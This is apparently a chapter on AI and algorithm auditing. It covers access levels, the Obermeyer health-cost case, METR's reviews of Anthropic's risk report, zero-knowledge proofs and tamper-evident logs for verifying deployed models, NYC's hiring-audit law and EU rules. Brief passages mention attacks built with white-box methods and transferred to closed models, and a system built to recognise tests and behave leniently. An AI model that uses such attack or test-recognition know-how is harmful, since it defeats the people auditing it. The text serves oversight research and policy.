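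| Training data and documents | What the screener learned to predict, and which problems the vendor already knew about | How the finished screener treats anyone |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors should see more than a system's outputs, partly because access to its internals speeds up the search for failures. A white-box auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use it to search for an input that makes the system fail. A black-box auditor has to guess, or estimate the gradient from many queries. A partial workaround is to develop attacks on an open model with white-box methods, then reuse the prompts on the closed one. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

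A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier could not predict from the model's internal activations whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views. An auditor could check the screener's activations for an applicant's group in the same way, but finding it there would prove little, because the screener might encode the group and never use it.

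Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box evidence because it can be attributed to the system under audit. Training data and documents can't be tied to one system in this way, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. Suppose the vendor trains the screener twice from different random starting points, and one version has an impact ratio of 0.8 and the other 0.9. The auditor could work out the deployed version's ratio from its recommendations, but perhaps not from the training files alone.

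Cen and Alur think auditors sometimes need more than outputs, because they can't tell from outputs alone what developers intended, which often matters in US law, or whether developers followed good practice. Around 2017, for instance, part of Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the resulting problems until 2019, and the public learned of them from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the training objectives might have made the company justify that choice earlier.

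The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit needs more scrutiny, and want every report to state what access the auditor had. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add only the access a particular test requires, partly because detailed access exposes more secrets and makes audits harder to standardise. Their approach works well when the auditor already knows what to test for, but otherwise the auditor may test for the wrong thing.

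### An accurate forecast of the wrong quantity

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and the health systems treated this as a measure of need. As Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, health systems had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

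Suppose two patients will each cost $10,000 next year. One has three chronic illnesses and sees a doctor regularly, while the other has five and rarely gets an appointment. An accurate forecast of cost gives both the same score. An auditor who compared the scores with actual bills would find nothing wrong, and the model's parameters would show only how the model calculated the forecast.

The researchers needed health records, which showed how ill the patients were, and they needed to know that the score was a forecast of cost. The study therefore strongly supports what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, but only weakly supports access to parameters. It also supports Cen and Alur's point about attribution, because the scores linked the disparity to the algorithm that hospitals were using. Documents could have shown that the algorithm was designed to predict cost, but not how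 many Black patients missed out as a result.

The screener could have the same flaw. If the vendor's documents show that it learned to predict whom managers hired, the auditor knows to ask whether those managers chose well. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who set the system's objective, what alternatives they considered, and which measurable quantity stands in for the real goal.

### When the company decides what outsiders read

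Documents are useful only if the auditor sees the relevant ones. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing unintended aims was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they had also read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

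The reviewers still had narrow access, since they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto makes published reviews as a whole hard to interpret, because readers may never learn of one that the company blocked.

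About two weeks later, METR published a second review on better terms, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

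### Secrecy, security and privacy

Vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Secrecy can also keep people from gaming the decisions. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing the rules for choosing which tax returns to audit would help tax cheats avoid an audit. A leaked model may be misused, and leaked training data may expose thousands of people's job applications.

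Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can examine a model without taking a copy of it. In one arrangement, the auditor writes an analysis program and tests it on a mock model. The vendor's servers then run the program on the real model and return only the results. In another, the auditor works in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, and employs over 300 inspectors. Contracts can also penalize leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

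These safeguards need careful design because some results that look harmless, such as the products of parameters and activations, might allow someone to reconstruct the parameters. The safeguards can also fail the people seeking evidence, as Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. When the New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. Partway through the search, all the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The New York Times had spent over 150 hours gathering evidence, and each side blamed the other for the loss.

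### Asking a court for access

Some laws give regulators a right of access, but a rejected applicant who sues usually has to persuade a judge to order it. Cen and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which the applicant must show why access is necessary before the company has to grant it, but can't show this without evidence from inside the system.

Courts declined to order disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties contested disclosure. In 2015, a California court reasoned that patents, articles and validation studies already described the method well enough. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies cited by the side opposing disclosure.

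To show why source code mattered, the New Jersey defendant could also point to FST, a similar program whose code another court had ordered disclosed. An audit of that code had found that FST left out some of the DNA data. Its documentation did not mention the omission, which researchers later showed could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The defendant had this example only because someone else had already obtained FST's code.

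Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for such disputes. It builds on existing legal principles of relevance, necessity and proportionality. For an applicant from group B who sues the vendor, it would work as follows:

1. The court asks whether the applicant can prove the claim with the access they have now, and whether they could prove it with the vendor's access. The test continues only if the answers are no and yes.
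2. The court works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. In a hiring case, this might be permission to query the screener, details of how the employer uses it, and a sample of applications. The court then compares the requested access with this baseline:

   requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk.

3. If the request passes, the vendor can offer an alternative, such as supervised testing. The alternative must be equally useful for proving the claim and must not lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

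The benefit is what the applicant would have to spend to recreate the access independently. The risk is the vendor's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose the baseline has a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $50,000, giving a ratio of 4. A request for the training data with a benefit of $300,000 and a risk of $60,000 has a ratio of 5 and passes. A request for the parameters with a benefit of $1 million and a risk of $2 million has a ratio of 0.5 and fails. A vendor could instead refuse all access and let the court draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing evidence.

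The test's main strength is that a company can't defeat every request by invoking trade secrets, because a request for the baseline always passes the second step. But the numbers would be rough guesses. A vendor would gain nothing by exaggerating every risk by the same factor, since the factor cancels out, but it could exaggerate the risk of the item it most wanted to hide. Replacement cost is also an odd measure of benefit, because an expensive model may contribute little to a particular claim. The third step corrects for this only if the vendor can find a suitable alternative.

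### Committing to a rule before using it

An auditor with full access to one screener still can't tell which screener the company will use on tomorrow's applications. As the section on later changes explained, the company could change its screener without changing any audited answer and still greatly increase the gap. Kroll and colleagues observe that publishing the rule has a similar weakness, because applicants can still wonder whether the company used that rule in their case.

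Kroll and colleagues want companies to be able to prove procedural regularity, which means applying an announced set of rules consistently in every decision. The rules can stay secret if the company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to them, which works like a sealed envelope. The company can't change the contents after sealing it, and nobody else can read them until the company opens it.

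A simple commitment uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. If R is the complete screener, including its parameters and cut-off, and r is a long random number, the commitment is

c = H(R, r).

Nobody knows a practical way to find a different screener and random number that give the same c, so publishing c commits the vendor to R. The random number r keeps R secret. Without it, someone who knew that the screener was a simple cut-off between 1 and 1,000 could hash all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matched. When the vendor later discloses the screener, for instance under a court order, it reveals R and r, and anyone can recalculate c to check that it matches the published value.

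### Proving one screening decision

Opening the envelope reveals the screener. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A proof for one applicant would work like this:

1. Before applications open, the vendor publishes c.
2. An applicant from group B submits a form, x.
3. The screener gives the form a score of 0.47. The cut-off is 0.5, so the output, y, is "do not recommend".
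4. The vendor generates a proof that it knows an R and an r for which H(R, r) = c and R(x) = y.
5. The applicant, or a regulator, runs a public checking program on c, x, y and the proof. If the program accepts, the recommendation came from the committed screener. The applicant learns neither the score nor the cut-off.

In many modern systems, the vendor's software encodes every step of the calculation in polynomials, formulas such as 3z² + 2z + 1. Two of these polynomials are identical if every step is correct and different if any step is wrong. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The vendor commits to the polynomials before the checker compares them at a random point. With a degree of 1 million and 10^38 points to choose from, a false proof would pass at most once in 10^32 attempts. Because a single wrong step makes the polynomials differ at nearly every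 point, this check almost never misses it, whereas a random sample of decisions can easily miss one bad decision. Extra random numbers keep the screener's own values hidden.

If the vendor attaches such proofs to its answers during the audit, the auditor knows that the results describe the screener committed to in c. An applicant who later receives a proof for the same c knows that the audited version made the decision. An update requires a new commitment, so the vendor can't replace the model unnoticed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, identifies this as a promising use, because people could see when a third party's evaluation no longer applies to the running model.

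Systems that make random choices need another safeguard. A vendor could run a chatbot repeatedly until it got a reply it liked, and then give a valid proof that the committed model had produced that reply. To prevent this, the vendor has to commit to a secret random seed in advance and combine it with a public number it can't control, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

### What the proofs cost

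Generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), citing work from 2024, described the best zero-knowledge methods for language models as thousands of times slower than normal use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve works on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times. If the screener took an hour to assess 2,000 applications, proving all the results at that overhead would take three to four days.

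Proving times for particular models vary widely. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, cites 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on a single processor core. It also cites the company Attestable's report of 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a powerful graphics processor. noze warns that the hardware, models and conditions differ too much for a comparison, and that outsiders could not yet re-run Attestable's benchmarks.

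An auditor can reduce the work by asking for proofs of only some decisions. The vendor would first commit to all its recommendations, and the auditor would then pick some at random. If 5% of the recommendations differed from what the screener the vendor had committed to would have produced, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the vendor could not prove.

Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. One of them, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), stores compact fingerprints of a model's internal activations. Somebody with a copy of the model can recompute the fingerprints and detect whether another model was substituted. This works for open models, or for a regulator with white-box access, but not for an applicant who has only the output.

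Another available option is hardware attestation. A chip measures the software loaded onto a server and signs the result with a key from its manufacturer. The auditor compares this measurement with that of the audited system. Anthropic has described a related design for keeping users' data readable only on servers that can be verified as trustworthy. But the auditor has to trust the chip, and noze notes that the manufacturer's guarantee for one widely used processor excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

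### Proving that a screener is fair

A vendor could use the same cryptography to prove a statement about many decisions at once. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a system ignores a particular attribute, such as race. Without revealing the committed screener's parameters, the vendor might also prove that the screener's selection rates differ between groups by less than 5 percentage points across 2,000 applications. The vendor should publish the commitment c before the auditor chooses the applications, because otherwise it could build a screener that looks fair only on those 2,000.

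FlashProve establishes which model produced a response. A proof about selection rates would also have to cover the 2,000 results, the applicants' groups and the arithmetic. Such proofs are easier for simple models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized research on using zero-knowledge proofs to verify how a company trained its model. The method would let regulators specify the guarantees they want without knowing any cryptography, but at that stage it worked only for logistic regression.

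The conclusion would hold only for the applications the proof covered, so the auditor would still have to draw the sample at random and check that the applications and group labels are real.

A commitment also doesn't stop a vendor from building a single screener that recognises tests, as Volkswagen's software did. The vendor could commit to a rule that treats anything resembling an audit query leniently, and every proof would still be correct. Testing with real applications drawn at random defends against this better than adding more cryptography.

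The proof also cannot show that the rule is just. The health algorithm could have used the same method to forecast every patient's costs, and so passed every check of procedural regularity. Kroll and colleagues say that consistent rules may still be bad policy. If a company proved that its screener applies its rule consistently, a regulator could concentrate on the rule itself, for example by asking whether past hiring decisions are a reasonable guide to who can do the job.

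### Logs that reveal tampering

Proofs and audits depend on records, which companies and governments don't always keep. In a Canadian immigration case that Cen and colleagues discuss, an applicant challenged a visa refusal that involved a tool called Chinook. The government deleted Chinook's spreadsheets every day, so the applicant could not examine the one the officer had used.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to the records detectable. In a simple version, the vendor numbers its decisions and links each entry to the one before:

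h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i).

Here h_i is the hash after entry i. Suppose the screener handles 1,000 applications in a day and the vendor sends the final hash, h_1,000, to a regulator that evening. If the vendor later changes entry 400 from "do not recommend" to "recommend", that entry's hash and every later hash change, so the recalculated h_1,000 no longer matches the regulator's copy. Deleting or inserting an entry has the same effect.

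The log can keep each application private, because each entry can be a commitment to the form, the recommendation and the version of the screener. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a protocol that combines such commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, so that the public can check that all decisions followed the same policy without seeing the details. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to secret surveillance orders. In its design, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions, prove that these are consistent, and jointly calculate statistics without revealing individual cases.

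Hashes can't show that an entry was true or complete when the vendor wrote it. A vendor could leave out an application, so each applicant needs a receipt to check against the log. Arranging the hashes in a tree lets the vendor prove that an entry is in a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes instead of the whole log. The vendor could also show the regulator one log and applicants another, unless everyone can check what they were shown against the same published hash.

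The vendor must also keep the files behind the commitments. If it deletes an old screener and its random number, the published 256-bit hash will still prove that the vendor committed to something, but no court will be able to recover the screener from the hash.

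## What New York City's mandatory hiring audits produced

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Employers that screen applicants with software must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish the selection rates and impact ratios. Researchers have since collected the published audits, and the New York State Comptroller has examined how the city enforced the law.

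### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to employers that rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions.

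An employer that interviews exactly the people its screener recommends therefore has to comply. The procedure is as follows:

1. An independent auditor obtains records of how the screener treated past applicants.
2. The auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.
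3. The auditor counts the people whose sex or race is unknown and leaves them out of the calculations.
4. The employer posts the results on its website, with the number of applicants in each group, the number of unknowns, the source of the data, the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool.
5. At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer notifies candidates who live in the city and tells them which characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

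The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate.

The law sets no pass mark. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not take any particular action after a bad result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might violate other anti-discrimination laws.

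DCWP's rule sets no minimum sample size. An auditor with too little data for a "statistically significant" audit may use other data, but DCWP has not defined statistical significance. One example in the rule divides 168 applicants into 14 combinations of race and sex, some with only four people. In a group of four, one applicant changes the rate by 25 percentage points. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 are 2.4%, so they must report the ratios for these groups too.

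### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices the way a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

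This doesn't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Some may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so they can't count the employers that failed to comply. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

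The problem arises mainly because coverage depends on how an employer uses a tool. Suppose one employer weights the screener's score at 40% and an interview and a reference at 30% each. The law applies because the score has the largest weight. If a second employer weights the same score at 40% and a skills test at 60%, the law doesn't apply. The same software would score applicants to both companies, but they couldn't find out which company had to have it audited. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

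Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argue that a lawsuit could cost much more. The real maximum is unclear because the law doesn't specify whether violations accumulate by system, applicant or job posting. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Some auditors also thought that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule.

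The published figures look much better than that. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York. Selective publication would explain this pattern well, but the published audits alone can't prove it.

### What the published audits contain

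In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. An industry report had found that over 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

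The search and analysis took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because DCWP keeps no public collection of the audits. Some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by one from 2024. For the other 12, the employers may have missed the deadline or stopped using the tool.

Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This share can be much higher than nine out of 386 (2.3%) because a full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

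Some of these low ratios are also weak evidence of bias. In the larger of the two examples in DCWP's rule, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17, and if it had selected one more, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups this small, which avoids erratic ratios but keeps those groups' results from the public. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

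Many audits did not follow the definition of the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The ratio can never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Nearly all of these audits came from a single firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method sometimes divided by the rate of a group that was not the highest. This can hide a disparity. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the lowest group's ratio is 0.75, but dividing by the middle group's rate gives 0.9.

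Basic facts were often missing too. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the tool was first used for 86% of the audits, although the law requires employers to publish it. For 62% they could not identify the job, which employers do not have to publish. Without a version number, they couldn't tell whether a change in the figures between years came from the applicants or from an update to the tool.

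### Applicants of unknown race

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. DCWP's larger example shows how this can matter. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%), so the impact ratio is 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If none of them gave their race, the ratio for all applicants could be higher or lower than 0.84, even if the White rate stayed at 51.7%.

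| Assumption about the 250 people | Selection rate for Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None is Black | 170 of 390 (43.6%) | 0.84 |
| 22 are Black, all rejected | 170 of 412 (41.3%) | 0.798 |
| 38 are Black, all rejected | 170 of 428 (39.7%) | 0.77 |
| All are Black, all rejected | 170 of 640 (26.6%) | 0.51 |
| All are Black, all selected | 420 of 640 (65.6%) | 1.27 |

Only 22 rejected Black applicants among the 250 would be enough to take the ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme possibilities, as in the last two rows, for every published ratio they could. If a group has a_app known applicants, of whom the tool selected a_sel, and x applicants are unknown, its selection rate must lie between

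a_sel / (a_app + x) and (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x).

Dividing both limits by the most selected group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio. The range extended below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios.

They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Under this assumption, about 38 of the 250 people in DCWP's example would be Black.

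Even the milder figure is possible but unlikely. With 38 Black applicants among those who withheld their race, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if the tool selected six or fewer of them (16%), compared with 44% of the Black applicants who gave their race. In DCWP's example, however, the race or sex of only about 9% of applicants is unknown, whereas in several real audits such applicants far outnumbered those with known race or sex. If as many applicants had withheld their race as had given it, with the same racial mix, a selection rate of 39% among the Black applicants who withheld it would be enough to bring the ratio below 0.8. That rate is quite plausible, so an audit with this much missing data can't show whether the tool's ratio is above or below 0.8.

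Auditors can find out how many of the applicants of unknown race the tool selected, which would narrow the range without revealing anyone's race. If the tool had selected 240 of the 250, at most ten could be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.82 (again with the White rate fixed). Gerchick and colleagues want the law to require this figure. Auditors could also infer race from names or other data, but DCWP forbids it. The ban protects applicants from wrong guesses, but the gaps in the data will remain until more people disclose their race.

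### Pooled data, invented data and the median

An employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. The rule allows auditors to combine records from several employers that use the same tool, if the employer publishing the audit contributes its own records or has never used the tool. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

Suppose an employer contributes 100 applicants from each group, and the screener recommended 50 from group A and 20 from group B. Its own impact ratio is 0.4. Other employers contribute 9,900 applicants from each group, with a selection rate of 50% for both. The pooled ratio is then

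4,970 / 5,000 = 0.994.

The employer can publish this figure as its bias audit. Pooling hid disparities in particular positions in the pymetrics data for the same reason. Readers often can't tell how much pooling took place. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted about tools from the vendor HireVue.

When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use "test data", for which DCWP has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real records, and the source was unclear in the rest. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Random scores from the same range give every group about the same rate, however biased the tool is, so these audits provide no evidence about the tool.

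For tools that give scores, using the median can also hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 500 from each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores, and 150 of them are from group A, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. Auditors can apply the median to any tool without knowing each employer's cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores, which would keep this advantage and let readers find the ratio at the cut-off an employer uses.

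Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. (Whether auditors can be independent of the companies that pay them is a separate problem.)

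### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

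Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. DCWP asks people who complain to name the tool and describe the suspected violation. Someone whose employer sent no notice will rarely know that one was used, so the law is hardest to enforce against employers that disclose the least.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and identified one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They said DCWP found fewer because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 potential violations are not rulings, but the difference is too large to dismiss as a matter of interpretation. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed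 these published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first argument is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and misses most of the problems in the audits it reads would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

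Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could enforce the law more actively without amending it.

DCWP has become more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new division for research and analytics. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Employers therefore have more reason to expect an investigation than they did in 2024. But Levine's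 priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and customer service, so the agency will have to divide its investigators between these and hiring audits.

### The value of an incomplete public record

The main defence of Local Law 144 is that it created the first public record of how hiring tools treat different groups. Wright and colleagues, who criticise the law at length, still think it has made a useful start. To publish an audit, an employer has to record outcomes and discuss what its software does, and may conclude that it doesn't need the software. One company told the researchers that it had chosen not to use its automated tools for jobs in New York.

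Much of the evidence against the audits comes from figures that the law made public. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data only because employers must publish the number of applicants whose demographic category is unknown. DCWP added that requirement after public comments on an earlier draft of the rules. Gerchick and colleagues have released their dataset so that others can repeat the analysis.

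The record is better evidence of how companies conduct audits than of how biased their tools are, which makes it much less useful for its original purposes. It can't show whether hiring software in New York is becoming fairer, because employers largely decide whether to appear in it. It doesn't help applicants much either. Someone who finds an impact ratio of 0.75 still doesn't know whether the employer's human recruiters would treat them better or worse, since no law requires similar figures for human recruiters. A published audit can also reassure readers more than its data justify.

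Some improvements would take little effort. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit each audit to a public register, in a standard format and with the tool's version number, before they use the tool. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer gives the result. The two changes would work best together, because using an unregistered screener would then be a violation in itself, and an investigator would not have to work out how much its score had counted.

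## Audit duties in European and American law

New York City's law specifies the ratios an auditor must calculate for hiring software but sets no pass mark or minimum sample. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, and its AI Act (2024) requires vendors of high-risk AI systems to assess them before sale. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House that commits them to outside audits.

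| | Digital Services Act | AI Act (high-risk systems) | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an audit | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Putting a system on the market, or substantially modifying it | Nothing in these two laws | A voluntary pledge |
| Who performs it | An outside organisation hired by the platform | Usually the vendor itself | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | An outside auditor hired by the company |
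| Evidence and sampling | A representative sample, with reasons for its size | Tests against thresholds that the vendor sets in advance | Industry standards, where suitable ones exist | No published rule |
| What the public sees | The audit report | An entry in an EU database, but not the assessment | Details of the auditor, but not the report | No published duty to release the audit |
| Sanction | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act | Usually up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Removal of the auditor from the registry | No legal penalty |

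None of these regimes would require the employer or the vendor to commission an outside audit of the résumé screener. The AI Act covers the screener if the vendor sells it in the EU, but lets the vendor do the assessment.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each very large platform and search engine to pay for an audit of its compliance with the Act. LinkedIn is one such platform, so an auditor has to examine how it recommends content, but not the software that employers use to screen applicants who come through LinkedIn.

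*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises, which is much more than black-box access. To address the risk that the tested system differs from the deployed one, the rules also treat an error or omission in a test environment as a "misstatement", just like a false figure in a document.

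For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers need the separate conclusions to tell a platform that broke one rule from one that broke them all.

Every conclusion, positive or negative, requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute, so neither compliance nor violation is the default. With only 100 applicants per group, an auditor could not tell whether the screener's gap exceeded a 5-point limit. The auditor could then reach neither conclusion and would have to explain why. A platform might therefore prefer to keep poor records, although obstructing the auditor would itself break the Act.

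The auditor bases the criteria for compliance on benchmarks that the platform supplies. If the platform meets a benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the conclusion is "positive with comments". Suppose a platform aims to answer 90% of complaints within a month, and the auditor finds that it answers 92% in that time. An auditor who accepted the benchmark but thought a month was rather slow would still pass the platform. This is a serious weakness, because the company being audited helps to set the standard it is judged by.

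An auditor may also be able to approve an algorithm without testing its outputs. The regulation always requires tests of the platform's internal controls, meaning its own procedures for ensuring compliance. For the algorithm itself, it always requires an analysis of information such as documents and logs, but requires tests only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. The preamble recommends that audits of algorithms include tests, such as reproducing the platform's accuracy figures or collecting data from the live service, but it only guides interpretation of the binding articles.

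### From "reasonable assurance" to a sample size

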